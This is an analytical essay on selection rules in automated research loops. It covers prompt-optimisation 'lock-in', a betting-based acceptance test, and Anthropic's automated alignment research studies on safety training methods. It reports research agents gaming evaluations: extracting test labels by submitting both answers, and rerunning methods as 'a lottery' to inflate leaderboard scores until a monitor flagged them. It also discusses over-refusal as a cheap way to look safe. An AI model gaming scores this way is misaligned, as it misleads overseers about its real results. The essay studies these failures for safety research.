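Hu and Tang's loop, like most such loops, used the same selection questions in every round. An instruction that wins partly by luck on those questions keeps its inflated score, which later candidates have to beat. If a candidate is lucky on the same questions, the two errors cancel. Otherwise, its real gain has to make up for the incumbent's luck, so a nominal cutoff of zero becomes stricter. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

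Autoresearch can develop a similar problem without any questions, because it compares each new run with the recorded score of the current best version. Suppose that no proposal has any effect and each run's score is independent noise. The first proposal beats the baseline half the time. The second has to beat both earlier scores, which happens a third of the time, and the chance keeps falling. Over 83 experiments, the agent would keep about 4 changes. According to Garry's List, the project's chart shows 15 kept out of 83, so luck alone probably doesn't explain its progress.

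After those 83 worthless proposals, the incumbent's recorded score would be about 2.4 standard deviations of seed noise better than its average over seeds. A change with a real benefit of one standard deviation would pass 76% of the time as the first proposal but only 9% of the time as the 84th. Rerunning the incumbent with a new seed for each comparison would restore the 76% pass rate but double the number of runs.

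Several of Hu and Tang's results fit this explanation. With 16 selection questions, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points from the eleventh round on. For changes adopted in the first round, the measured gain was 9.1 points too high, almost exactly the 9.0 that the calculation for fresh questions predicts. For changes that replaced an incumbent already selected on the same questions, it was only 5.2 points too high, though the same calculation predicts 9.7.

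It is less clear whether lock-in causes loops to reject real improvements. In loops with 256 selection questions, only 1.7% of late candidates beat the incumbent on those questions, while 16% beat it on the held-out questions. But most of that 16% were ahead by less than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so they could be small improvements that the loop wrongly dropped or not improvements at all.

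Hu and Tang did not isolate the mechanism causally, but in one setting with three runs, they tried drawing new selection questions every round. Those loops adopted 33 changes instead of 16, and 39% of the changes were harmful, compared with 25%. The final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The comparison is weak, partly because the loops with new questions also had fewer valid candidates per round. Still, a hidden cutoff could be useful here, since the best cutoff is above zero when most proposals do harm.

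### A test based on betting

Before Hu and Tang's study, *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) had proposed replacing greedy acceptance with a statistical test. PACE gives the incumbent and one candidate the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, on each remaining question, bets half the current stake on the candidate. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 if the candidate was right and halved if the incumbent was. The loop adopts the candidate if the stake reaches 20.

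If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever turning a stake of 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even though the loop checks the stake after every question and stops as soon as the answer is clear. But it applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 such candidates could still adopt about five.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 40 selection questions. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful sentence that the loop could remove. Greedy acceptance adopted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on separate questions. PACE adopted only the real improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods reached the same accuracy. With the larger model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance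 gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be noise.

In another experiment, no substantial improvement was available and the models' answers were partly random. Greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE adopted almost no changes. At least 72% of the changes that greedy acceptance adopted were useless or harmful, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Hu and Tang saw similar losses in their early runs, but not in their pre-registered study.

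PACE did well in the first experiment partly because the planted improvement was very large. To reach a stake of 20, a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is a measured gain of 20 points on 40 questions or 50 points on 16. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18. ZayxShawn advises against using PACE when real gains are tiny and missing one is worse than adopting a useless change.

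### Better decisions, but no better runs

Hu and Tang first compared acceptance rules on isolated decisions, drawing fresh questions each time. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. PACE gained 0.02 points because it almost never accepted a candidate. The best rule gained 0.28 points per decision. It accepted a candidate only if the measured gain and its shrunk estimate were both positive, and earlier pilot runs determined the amount of shrinkage.

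This calibrated rule did better mainly because it accepted fewer candidates. It adopted a candidate in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. Under both rules, well over half of the adopted candidates were harmful. A rule that always made the best choice would have gained 1.40 points per decision.

The advantage disappeared in the pre-registered study of whole runs. The table shows final held-out gains with 16 selection questions. The significance test counts the questions on which the candidate and incumbent disagree and uses a 5% threshold. "Confirm" means choosing the best candidate on half the questions and adopting it only if it also wins on the other half.

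| Model and task | Greedy | Significance test | Confirm | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |
| Average | 7.2 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Across 32 runs, greedy acceptance adopted 69 changes, of which 19 were harmful. The significance test adopted three changes, none of them harmful, but ended with less than a third of greedy acceptance's gain. With so few questions, a candidate's improvement is significant only if it corrects at least five of the incumbent's errors without adding any, a measured gain of 31 points. When Hu and Tang used 64 questions, a smaller gain was enough for significance, and the test's average gain rose to 7.7 points, compared with 9.3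 for greedy acceptance.

The calibrated rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 behind to 0.1 ahead, so any benefit in these settings is likely to be small. Its pilot data may have contributed to the shortfall, especially on GSM8K, where they came from a single run. Hu and Tang did not include PACE in this study, but in their earlier runs a similar betting test adopted no changes when it used 16 questions. With 64 questions, it came close to greedy acceptance for the smaller model on TREC but fell well short for the larger one.

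Lock-in may explain why good isolated decisions did not lead to better runs. The isolated decisions used fresh questions, so greedy acceptance had no hidden cutoff to screen out harmful proposals. In a whole run, the incumbent's lucky score may already make the greedy rule stricter, and adding an explicit cutoff could make it too strict. Mistakes are also easy to undo in these loops, because a later rewrite can replace the entire instruction. They are harder to undo in a training recipe that accumulates code and complexity, so greedy acceptance might do worse there.

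Researchers can check a loop's progress with relatively few extra evaluations, whichever rule it uses. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the incumbent near the end of each run on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. For loops with 16 selection questions, this check took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. It removed an average overstatement of 10.8 points and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points. Confirming a gain that small would take a few hundred questions.

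## Automated alignment research: selection rules applied to safety training

Loops of this kind are now also used for safety training. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which Claude agents proposed training methods, tested them on small models and ranked the results. Both studies describe their selection rules in enough detail to work out which methods the rules favour or drop.

### Weak teachers and strong students

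The April study, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, concerns a problem that people may face when they have to supervise models more capable than themselves. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor. It labels training data for a stronger model, with many mistakes, and the agents look for ways to train the strong model well despite them. Their score is the performance gap recovered:

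(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half of the gap.

The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 0.97.

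The agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and see the score each time, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation of models. If seed noise is 1 point of accuracy and the gap is 20 points, the best of 20 seeds would look about 0.09 better on the gap measure than it is. That error is substantial when comparing two good methods, but small next to the difference between 0.23 and 0.97.

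Some agents also discovered test labels by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing how the score changed. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of research.

Results on new tasks are better evidence that the gains were real. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the 0.97 method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice what the best human-tuned method recovered on code. Another of the agents' best methods recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. The researchers allowed retuning of the methods' settings for each task, which may have raised these scores a little. Still, a method that had scored well only because of lucky seeds would be unlikely to recover nearly the whole gap on a different task.

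### Half a point on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. This was not the 0.97 method but a different one, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small models. (Anthropic's shorter announcement calls it the most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as the 0.78 one.)

The method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on each kind of example. It combines that estimate with the strong model's predictions from before training to guess the correct label, trains the student on these guesses, and then repeats the process using the student's predictions.

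On Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved accuracy on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues explain that the method depends on the strong model having clear preferences between answers, and on Anthropic's production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they failed to elicit what the model had learned. They asked it only to choose A or B in a single token and did not, for example, let it reason first.

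A one-point improvement cutoff and a significance threshold would each drop this method. It is unknown whether that would be a mistake. The half-point improvement came from the best of several configurations, so it may be slightly inflated, but a better way of asking for the model's opinion could show a larger benefit. The result is measured in points of accuracy rather than as a share of the gap, so it can't be compared directly with 0.78.

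Testing on small models can also lead researchers to reject useful ideas. In the April study, ideas that relied on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed because the models were too weak, and Wen and colleagues think these ideas might work in more capable models.

A bad score can also have an easily fixed cause. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with an evolutionary search, which uses only scores to decide what to try next. Such a search may abandon a whole line of research if unstable training produces a negative score. An agent that reads the training logs can find the setting that caused the instability, correct it and rerun the experiment. This observation comes from development runs, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests an easy way to rescue some wrongly dropped changes. The agents also record all failed attempts, so a team can revisit them.

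### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which gave agents a broader task. They chose ten ways in which models behave badly and, for each, a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature and wrote training methods. For each method, they trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the result to a shared leaderboard. They could not use a stronger model to write the training data. The study covers 1,601 methods.

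| Alignment failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in documents or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
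| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source document does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
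| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The gap here is the difference between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Each failure was measured on three to five benchmarks, and the percentages combine them.

### One benchmark can reduce the score to zero

For each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The leaderboard ranked methods by the geometric mean of these shares: multiply n shares together and take the nth root. If a method fails to improve even one benchmark, its total is zero. Here is an invented example:

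| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 50% | 70% | 0.40 |
| C | 40% | 58% | 0.30 |
| D | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The four shares have an ordinary average of 0.30 but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes only 5% of the gap on every benchmark would score 0.05 and rank higher.

Noise makes the rule stricter. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average. If training changes the verdict on a fifth of them, each measured gain has a standard error of about 3 points. A method that truly adds 3 points to each of four benchmarks would then score zero more than half the time, because at least one of the four measured gains would probably be zero or negative. A method that truly adds 10 points to each would almost never score zero, and a worthless method would score above zero about one time in 16. The rule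 therefore acts much like a strict cutoff, excluding most worthless methods and many with modest but broad benefits.

In one of the study's side experiments, agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, and Chen and colleagues then tested the best method on others. It closed 71% of the gap on the original benchmark and 69% on a held-out test in which the model uses tools. But it closed only 2% on another benchmark and did worse than the untrained model on one more, so the main study's rule would have scored it zero and discarded it.

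Chen and colleagues use this experiment to make a good case for scoring several benchmarks at once. When they repeated it with three jailbreak benchmarks, optimising for any one of them barely improved the average result on the others. A method that defends against one kind of attack but weakens the model against another may not be worth adopting as it is, but it could be a useful part of a better method, which a score of zero doesn't show.

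The researchers dropped the plain geometric mean when they scored ten safety dimensions together in two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The untrained models were already close to the safe end on most dimensions, so a good method could easily have failed to improve one dimension and scored zero. The replacement score is the geometric mean over only the dimensions that improved, multiplied by the share of dimensions that improved. The method in the invented example would score 0.29 instead of zero.

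In the 32-billion-parameter model, only 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten dimensions, so the plain geometric mean would have given a score of zero to the other 224, including one of the ten best that passed every check.

The new formula creates its own problem by penalizing some small gains. If the invented method also closed 0.1% of the gap on benchmark D, its score would fall from 0.29 to 0.09, because the geometric mean would now include that gain. The method would have to close about 12% of the gap on D to get back to 0.29. An ordinary average, with a separate rule against significant losses, would avoid both problems.

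### A capability check that misses ten-point losses

Safety training can make a model less useful, so each method in the main study also had to pass a capability check. The check used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's.

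The rule is lenient. If the untrained model scores 75% on 200 questions, its interval extends about 6 points on either side, and the trained model's interval is about as wide. The intervals therefore overlap until the score has fallen by about 12 points. Chen and colleagues put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

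The best methods used much of this allowance. IFEval scores fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. GSM8K scores fell by 10 points under the reward-hacking method. MMLU scores stayed the same or rose under eight of the ten.

All ten IFEval scores fell after training. Each fall was small enough to pass the check, but together they are hard to explain by chance. If training had no effect on instruction-following, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. Some methods share an untrained model, so the ten comparisons are not fully independent, but the size of the falls also suggests a real loss. Anthropic's summary of the study, which describes fixes that improved safety "without degrading capabilities", is therefore too strong.

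A check this lenient almost never rejects a harmless safety method. The trained and untrained models answered the same questions, so the researchers could have made the check more precise by comparing the models question by question. If training changed whether the model was right on a fifth of the IFEval prompts, a drop of more than about 6 points would have been statistically significant. A rule against any significant loss would then have rejected the reported methods for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination.

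A pass/fail check gives the agents no reason to prefer a 2-point loss to a 10-point one if both pass. If the leaderboard had subtracted a penalty for every point lost, it would have favoured methods that did less damage, without rejecting a large safety gain because of a small loss. The agents might then have found such methods.

### A much tighter check on refusals

The simplest way to make a model look safe is to make it refuse more. In the single-benchmark jailbreak experiments, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 29% for those that passed. With the worst method, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

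In the runs on larger models, a judge therefore rated excessive refusal from 1 to 10 in each of 548 audit conversations. A submission failed if the lower end of the interval around its average rating was above a limit that the researchers had set from the untrained model. These are the most informative cases:

| Model and submission | Safety score | Average refusal rating (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
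|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, best accepted | 21.6 | 1.047 (1.024–1.071) | 1.024 | pass |
| 32 billion parameters, highest score | 48.0 | 1.871 (1.719–2.028) | 1.024 | fail |
| 72 billion parameters, best accepted | 38.7 | 1.015 (1.004–1.030) | 1.005 | pass |
| 72 billion parameters, highest score that failed only on refusals | 42.8 | 1.034 (1.011–1.061) | 1.005 | fail |

The 32-billion-parameter submission with a safety score of 48.0 clearly refused too much. The two 72-billion-parameter submissions are harder to tell apart. A model would average about 1.034 if the judge gave it the worst rating in two of the 548 conversations and the best in all the others, and about 1.015 if it got the worst rating in only one. Both accepted winners passed by 0.001 or less, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge real measurement noise in the verdict on the 72-billion-parameter winner.

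The strictness may be reasonable because the audit conversations are adversarial. Few of them may contain a harmless request, so a small rise in the average could reflect a large change in how the model treats those few. A separate set of ordinary requests would give a clearer answer. The study tolerated a 12-point loss in instruction-following in its small models but rejected one of its best methods for a larger model over a difference of a few hundredths of a point. In both cases, the amount of harm the check allowed depended mainly on how precisely the researchers had measured that harm.

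### Thirty human ideas

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, who proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise it based on results. The team implemented each idea and trained with three seeds.

For three of the seven failures (social bias, reward hacking and power seeking), no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Ten of the 30 ideas targeted these failures. The only idea for power seeking closed 23% of the safety gap but failed the capability check, and the nine ideas for the other two all scored zero. The paper doesn't give totals for how many of the 30 ideas the geometric mean and the capability check each eliminated, so readers can't tell which eliminated more.

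Scores for the same failure also varied widely. On deception, Anthropic reports that the six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, and that the agents' best method did about 20% better than the best human idea. The best human idea must therefore have closed nearly 70% of the gap, and the other five about 10% on average.

A zero on the first attempt is weak evidence against an idea. On social bias, the agents worked for 6.7 hours before they produced a method that passed the check and scored above zero, and they eventually closed 60% of the gap. If the agents had had only one attempt, as the human researchers did, they would probably have scored zero too.

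To see whether the 30 human ideas would do better with more work, the team gave each one to a new group of agents as a starting point. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents could abandon the human idea after a fair trial, so this result doesn't show that the ideas that had scored zero were good.

### Did the selected methods hold up?

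Most of the evidence suggests that the methods these rules selected work beyond the scored benchmarks. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues then picked one leading method for each failure by held-out score and tested it in two further ways. They applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, some from a different model family, and the gains persisted. They also ran audits with Petri, a program in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. The audits are the cleaner test because the researchers had already used the held-out benchmark to choose the methods. The largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters,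 so the results are encouraging for moderate increases in size but are weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

For two failures, the team also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, counting only those that passed the capability check and scored above zero. Lower ratings indicate greater safety.

| | Untrained model | Bottom of leaderboard | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
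|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

For deception, a cutoff just above zero would have kept a method that made the model significantly worse, while keeping only the top tenth would have discarded a method that did as well in the audit as the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method produced a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 for the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop predicting audit results beyond a certain point, that the small models may have little room for further improvement, or that gains may continue too slowly to detect with only four methods per failure. Luck at the top of the leaderboard could also contribute.

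Another experiment suggests that two methods with similar scores can differ a lot in audits. The team ran extra searches that accepted only unusual ideas. On power seeking, the best new method matched the previous best's benchmark score of 41% but was far safer in the audit. On sycophancy, the best new method scored 34%, compared with 23% for the ordinary search after a similar number of attempts, but it did worse in the audit and was barely better than the untrained model. Researchers with several methods near the top should therefore audit them all before discarding any.

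The most realistic test used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and training on the best set closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The 65% is probably a little too high, because the same audit was used to choose the best of many attempts. The result is still good evidence that this kind of search can find useful safety training for a large model when it tests on that model directly.

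### Lucky scores and repeated attempts

Chen and colleagues point out that their agents' headline scores are biased upward, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. If noise were 4 points and all 150 methods were equally good, the best would look about 10 points better than it was. The methods differ in quality, so the real bias is probably smaller. This bias could explain a good part of the 26% on sycophancy but very little of the 82% on deception. Further deception runs averaged 85%, so the main run's score was not unusually high, although each of those scores is also the best from its run.

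Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard. It was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, and the researchers excluded it.

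Repeating a run is good practice if the agent reports the average. It became cheating here because the leaderboard rewarded the highest score. If the leaderboard had averaged all runs of the same method, re-runs would have made its rankings more accurate, and agents would have gained nothing on average by repeating runs in the hope of a higher score.

The best score from a whole search is also noisy. When the team removed parts of the agents' set-up one at a time, the best sycophancy score after 150 methods ranged from 17% to 29%. But scores varied more between repeated searches with the same set-up than between different set-ups, so the team treats the comparison as only suggestive.

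### Failures without a benchmark

All of these rules need a measurable result. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that estimating how likely the next model is to be scheming, or hiding its real aims, involves tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A leaderboard can't reliably rank methods for such tasks, however many runs it averages. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has begun to analyse the logs of its own automated research to find out how failures depend on the choice of task and metric (*automated alignment runs are hard to study*).

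Other failures may be measurable but slow to appear. Chen and colleagues expect some to emerge only when a model works on a task for days, and a team may need many such runs to observe them reliably. The team could then test far fewer methods than the 1,601 in the August study, and its results for each would be less precise.

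## Safety training whose benefit is modest or appears only in larger models

A safety method can look useless because the test model is too small. The model may lack an ability that the method depends on, or it may not yet behave badly enough for the method to have anything to fix. Running more seeds doesn't help in either case, because the true effect in the small model is close to zero. Pretraining changes whose gains grow with model size have the same problem. The problem doesn't affect every method, since the leading ones that Anthropic's agents found on small models also worked on somewhat larger ones.

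For most of the methods below, nobody reports applying a cutoff, so we can only infer whether one would have excluded them. The methods are also published successes, so they can show that a cutoff might wrongly drop a useful safety method, but not how often this happens.

### Human feedback and the alignment tax

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training that turned language models into chat assistants. People pick the better of two answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Researchers worried that RLHF would make models worse at other tasks, a loss they call the alignment tax.

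Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether RLHF lowered accuracy, a loss known as an alignment tax, in seven Anthropic models. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the last. The researchers averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA, and plotted the averages without listing the scores. Accuracy fell after RLHF in the smaller models, a tax they call "severe". At 13 and 52 billion parameters, accuracy rose when the prompt contained only the question and stayed about the same when it also included solved examples. Models trained on Python code showed a similar pattern on HumanEval.

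RLHF would therefore have failed a strict capability check on one of the smaller models and passed the same check at 13 billion parameters. This case is hypothetical, because Anthropic trained all the sizes and describes no such rule. But Bai and colleagues warned in a footnote that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. A few months earlier, Askell, Bai and colleagues had reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that the benefits of modest alignment methods increase with model size.

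The conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm was also weaker in larger models. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight made the smallest preference model 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness, but the largest only 1.5% less accurate. A team that tolerated a loss of up to 3% would have rejected the heavier weighting in the smallest model and accepted it in the largest.

Model size may be only part of the explanation. Nearly all the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited the largest models best. The training recipe also mattered. For InstructGPT, an earlier chat model, OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text into RLHF to avoid losing general ability. A team whose small model failed the check could have tried the same mix before giving up on human feedback.

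### Telling a model not to stereotype

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether RLHF-trained models become less biased when told to be. They used models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. One benchmark, BBQ, includes questions that can't be answered from the text, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The bias score is 0 for an unbiased model and 1 for a model that always picks the stereotyped answer.

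In models below 22 billion parameters, the bias score was close to 0 even without the instruction. In larger models it rose to as much as 0.20. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction reduced the score by about 43%, and asking the model to reason first about how to avoid bias reduced it by about 84%.

Another benchmark, Winogender, tests whether a model chooses pronouns according to how many women work in an occupation. Without the instruction, the correlation between pronoun choice and the share of women was about 0.6 at every model size. The instruction lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

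An improvement cutoff on a 13-billion-parameter model would have rejected the instruction after either test. On BBQ, the team could have seen from the starting score that there was no bias to remove. On Winogender, the starting score did show bias and the instruction did not reduce it, so even a careful team would have concluded that the instruction fails. That conclusion would have been correct for this model but wrong for larger ones.

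Tests on small models can also miss side effects. In a third experiment, models advised a professor on whether to admit law students to a class. The 175-billion-parameter model was 3% less likely to admit Black students than otherwise identical white ones. With the instruction and the reasoning step, it was 7% more likely to admit them. Models below 52 billion parameters showed almost no difference by race, with or without the plain instruction.

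*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested seven open models from 355 million to 70 billion parameters. Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model with thorough safety training, became less biased when told to, despite being well below the earlier threshold of 22 billion parameters. It also beat every Llama 2 model on BBQ, including the one with 70 billion parameters. In the 2023 study, a model of almost the same size (3.5 billion) had shown no such benefit. A 1-billion-parameter model still got worse with the instruction, and two GPT-2 models could not answer in the right format.

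Better training probably explains much of the change, but Liu and colleagues compared models from different families and scored bias differently, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of size. Researchers also disagree about what the models are doing. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that they are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. If a team's records show that a method had no effect in a small 2023 model, the method is worth retesting in a newer one.

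### Removing hazardous knowledge

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts by deleting them from its pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, filtering lowered a "medium" model's accuracy from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%. It did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, prose or code.

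Filtering lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its above-chance accuracy (2.9 of 8.7 points), which the researchers report as a 33% reduction. If the 0.4 given for each score is a standard error that covers every source of noise, the difference has a standard error of about 0.57 points, and the effect is about five times that. The researchers don't state how many seeds they used, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

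Now suppose that a smaller model scores 27% before filtering, and that filtering again removes a third of its knowledge beyond chance. Its accuracy would fall by only 0.7 points. With the same precision, these rules would decide as follows, ignoring luck in the measurement:

| Rule for keeping the filter | Medium model (fall of 2.9 points) | Smaller model (fall of 0.7 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by at least 3 points | drop | drop |
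| Accuracy falls by at least 1 point | keep | drop |
| Accuracy falls by at least 2 standard errors | keep | drop |
| Knowledge beyond chance falls by at least a quarter | keep | keep |

Only the last rule treats the two models alike. It would often give the wrong answer for the smaller model, because the standard error is more than half a point and that model scores only 2 points above chance.

These decisions are reconstructions, but the study also describes a choice its team actually made. The team first ranked its classifiers on artificial documents. The best, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed documents and false alarms) of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned model had 0.94. Running Sonnet over all the data would have taken too much compute, so the researchers tried it as a second step after the small model. In pretraining, this combination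 slightly increased hazardous knowledge, while the small model alone reduced it. They chose the small model, which they would have dropped if they had kept only the top scorer from the first test.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In early experiments, the smaller models did so badly on medical exam questions, even without filtering, that the tests could not show whether filtering worked. The researchers then measured the smaller models' loss on medical articles instead of rejecting filtering, and this measure did reveal the effect.

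Filtering medical text out of the training data had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, deleting individual medical tokens left a model no better on medical text than one trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were deleted instead, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who tested only a small model would have found that filtering works but underestimated its effect.

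Resistance to tampering may also differ between small and large models. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model of about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one on medical text after further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters resisted up to 300 million tokens of training on biological threats. The two studies removed different knowledge and measured its return differently, so model size may not explain the difference. Still, a team that required strong resistance to retraining could have abandoned filtering after an experiment like the first.

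Some researchers also oppose filtering on safety grounds. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues for marking hazardous sentences instead of deleting them, and finds that models refuse more precisely when they retain more knowledge of the subject. Rathi and Radford, however, found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained without it.

Anthropic later decided against filtering as a defence against chemical and biological misuse. Removing only very specific information had a small effect, and removing enough to matter would probably have made the models much less useful for science. The company also expected filtering to help less as models became better at looking things up. The small effect therefore contributed to the decision, but Anthropic weighed it with other considerations and did not describe a fixed cutoff. Outsiders can't tell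 whether the decision was a mistake without knowing what a more thorough filter would have achieved.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on behaviour. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them may learn to act that way.

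The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For one model, it filtered out most text about AI. For another, it left the data unfiltered and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems have a tempting chance to misbehave but don't take it. It then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The invented documents covered situations like those in the main scenarios but not those in the held-out ones.

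| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, main scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios | General score after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 48% |
| Unfiltered, with positive examples | 9% | 6% | 45% |

Positive examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both gave about the same result as positive examples alone. The measured gain from filtering therefore depends on the order of the tests. A team that tried filtering first would measure a gain of 14 points and keep the filter, but if it had already added positive examples, it would measure almost no gain and would reasonably drop the filter.

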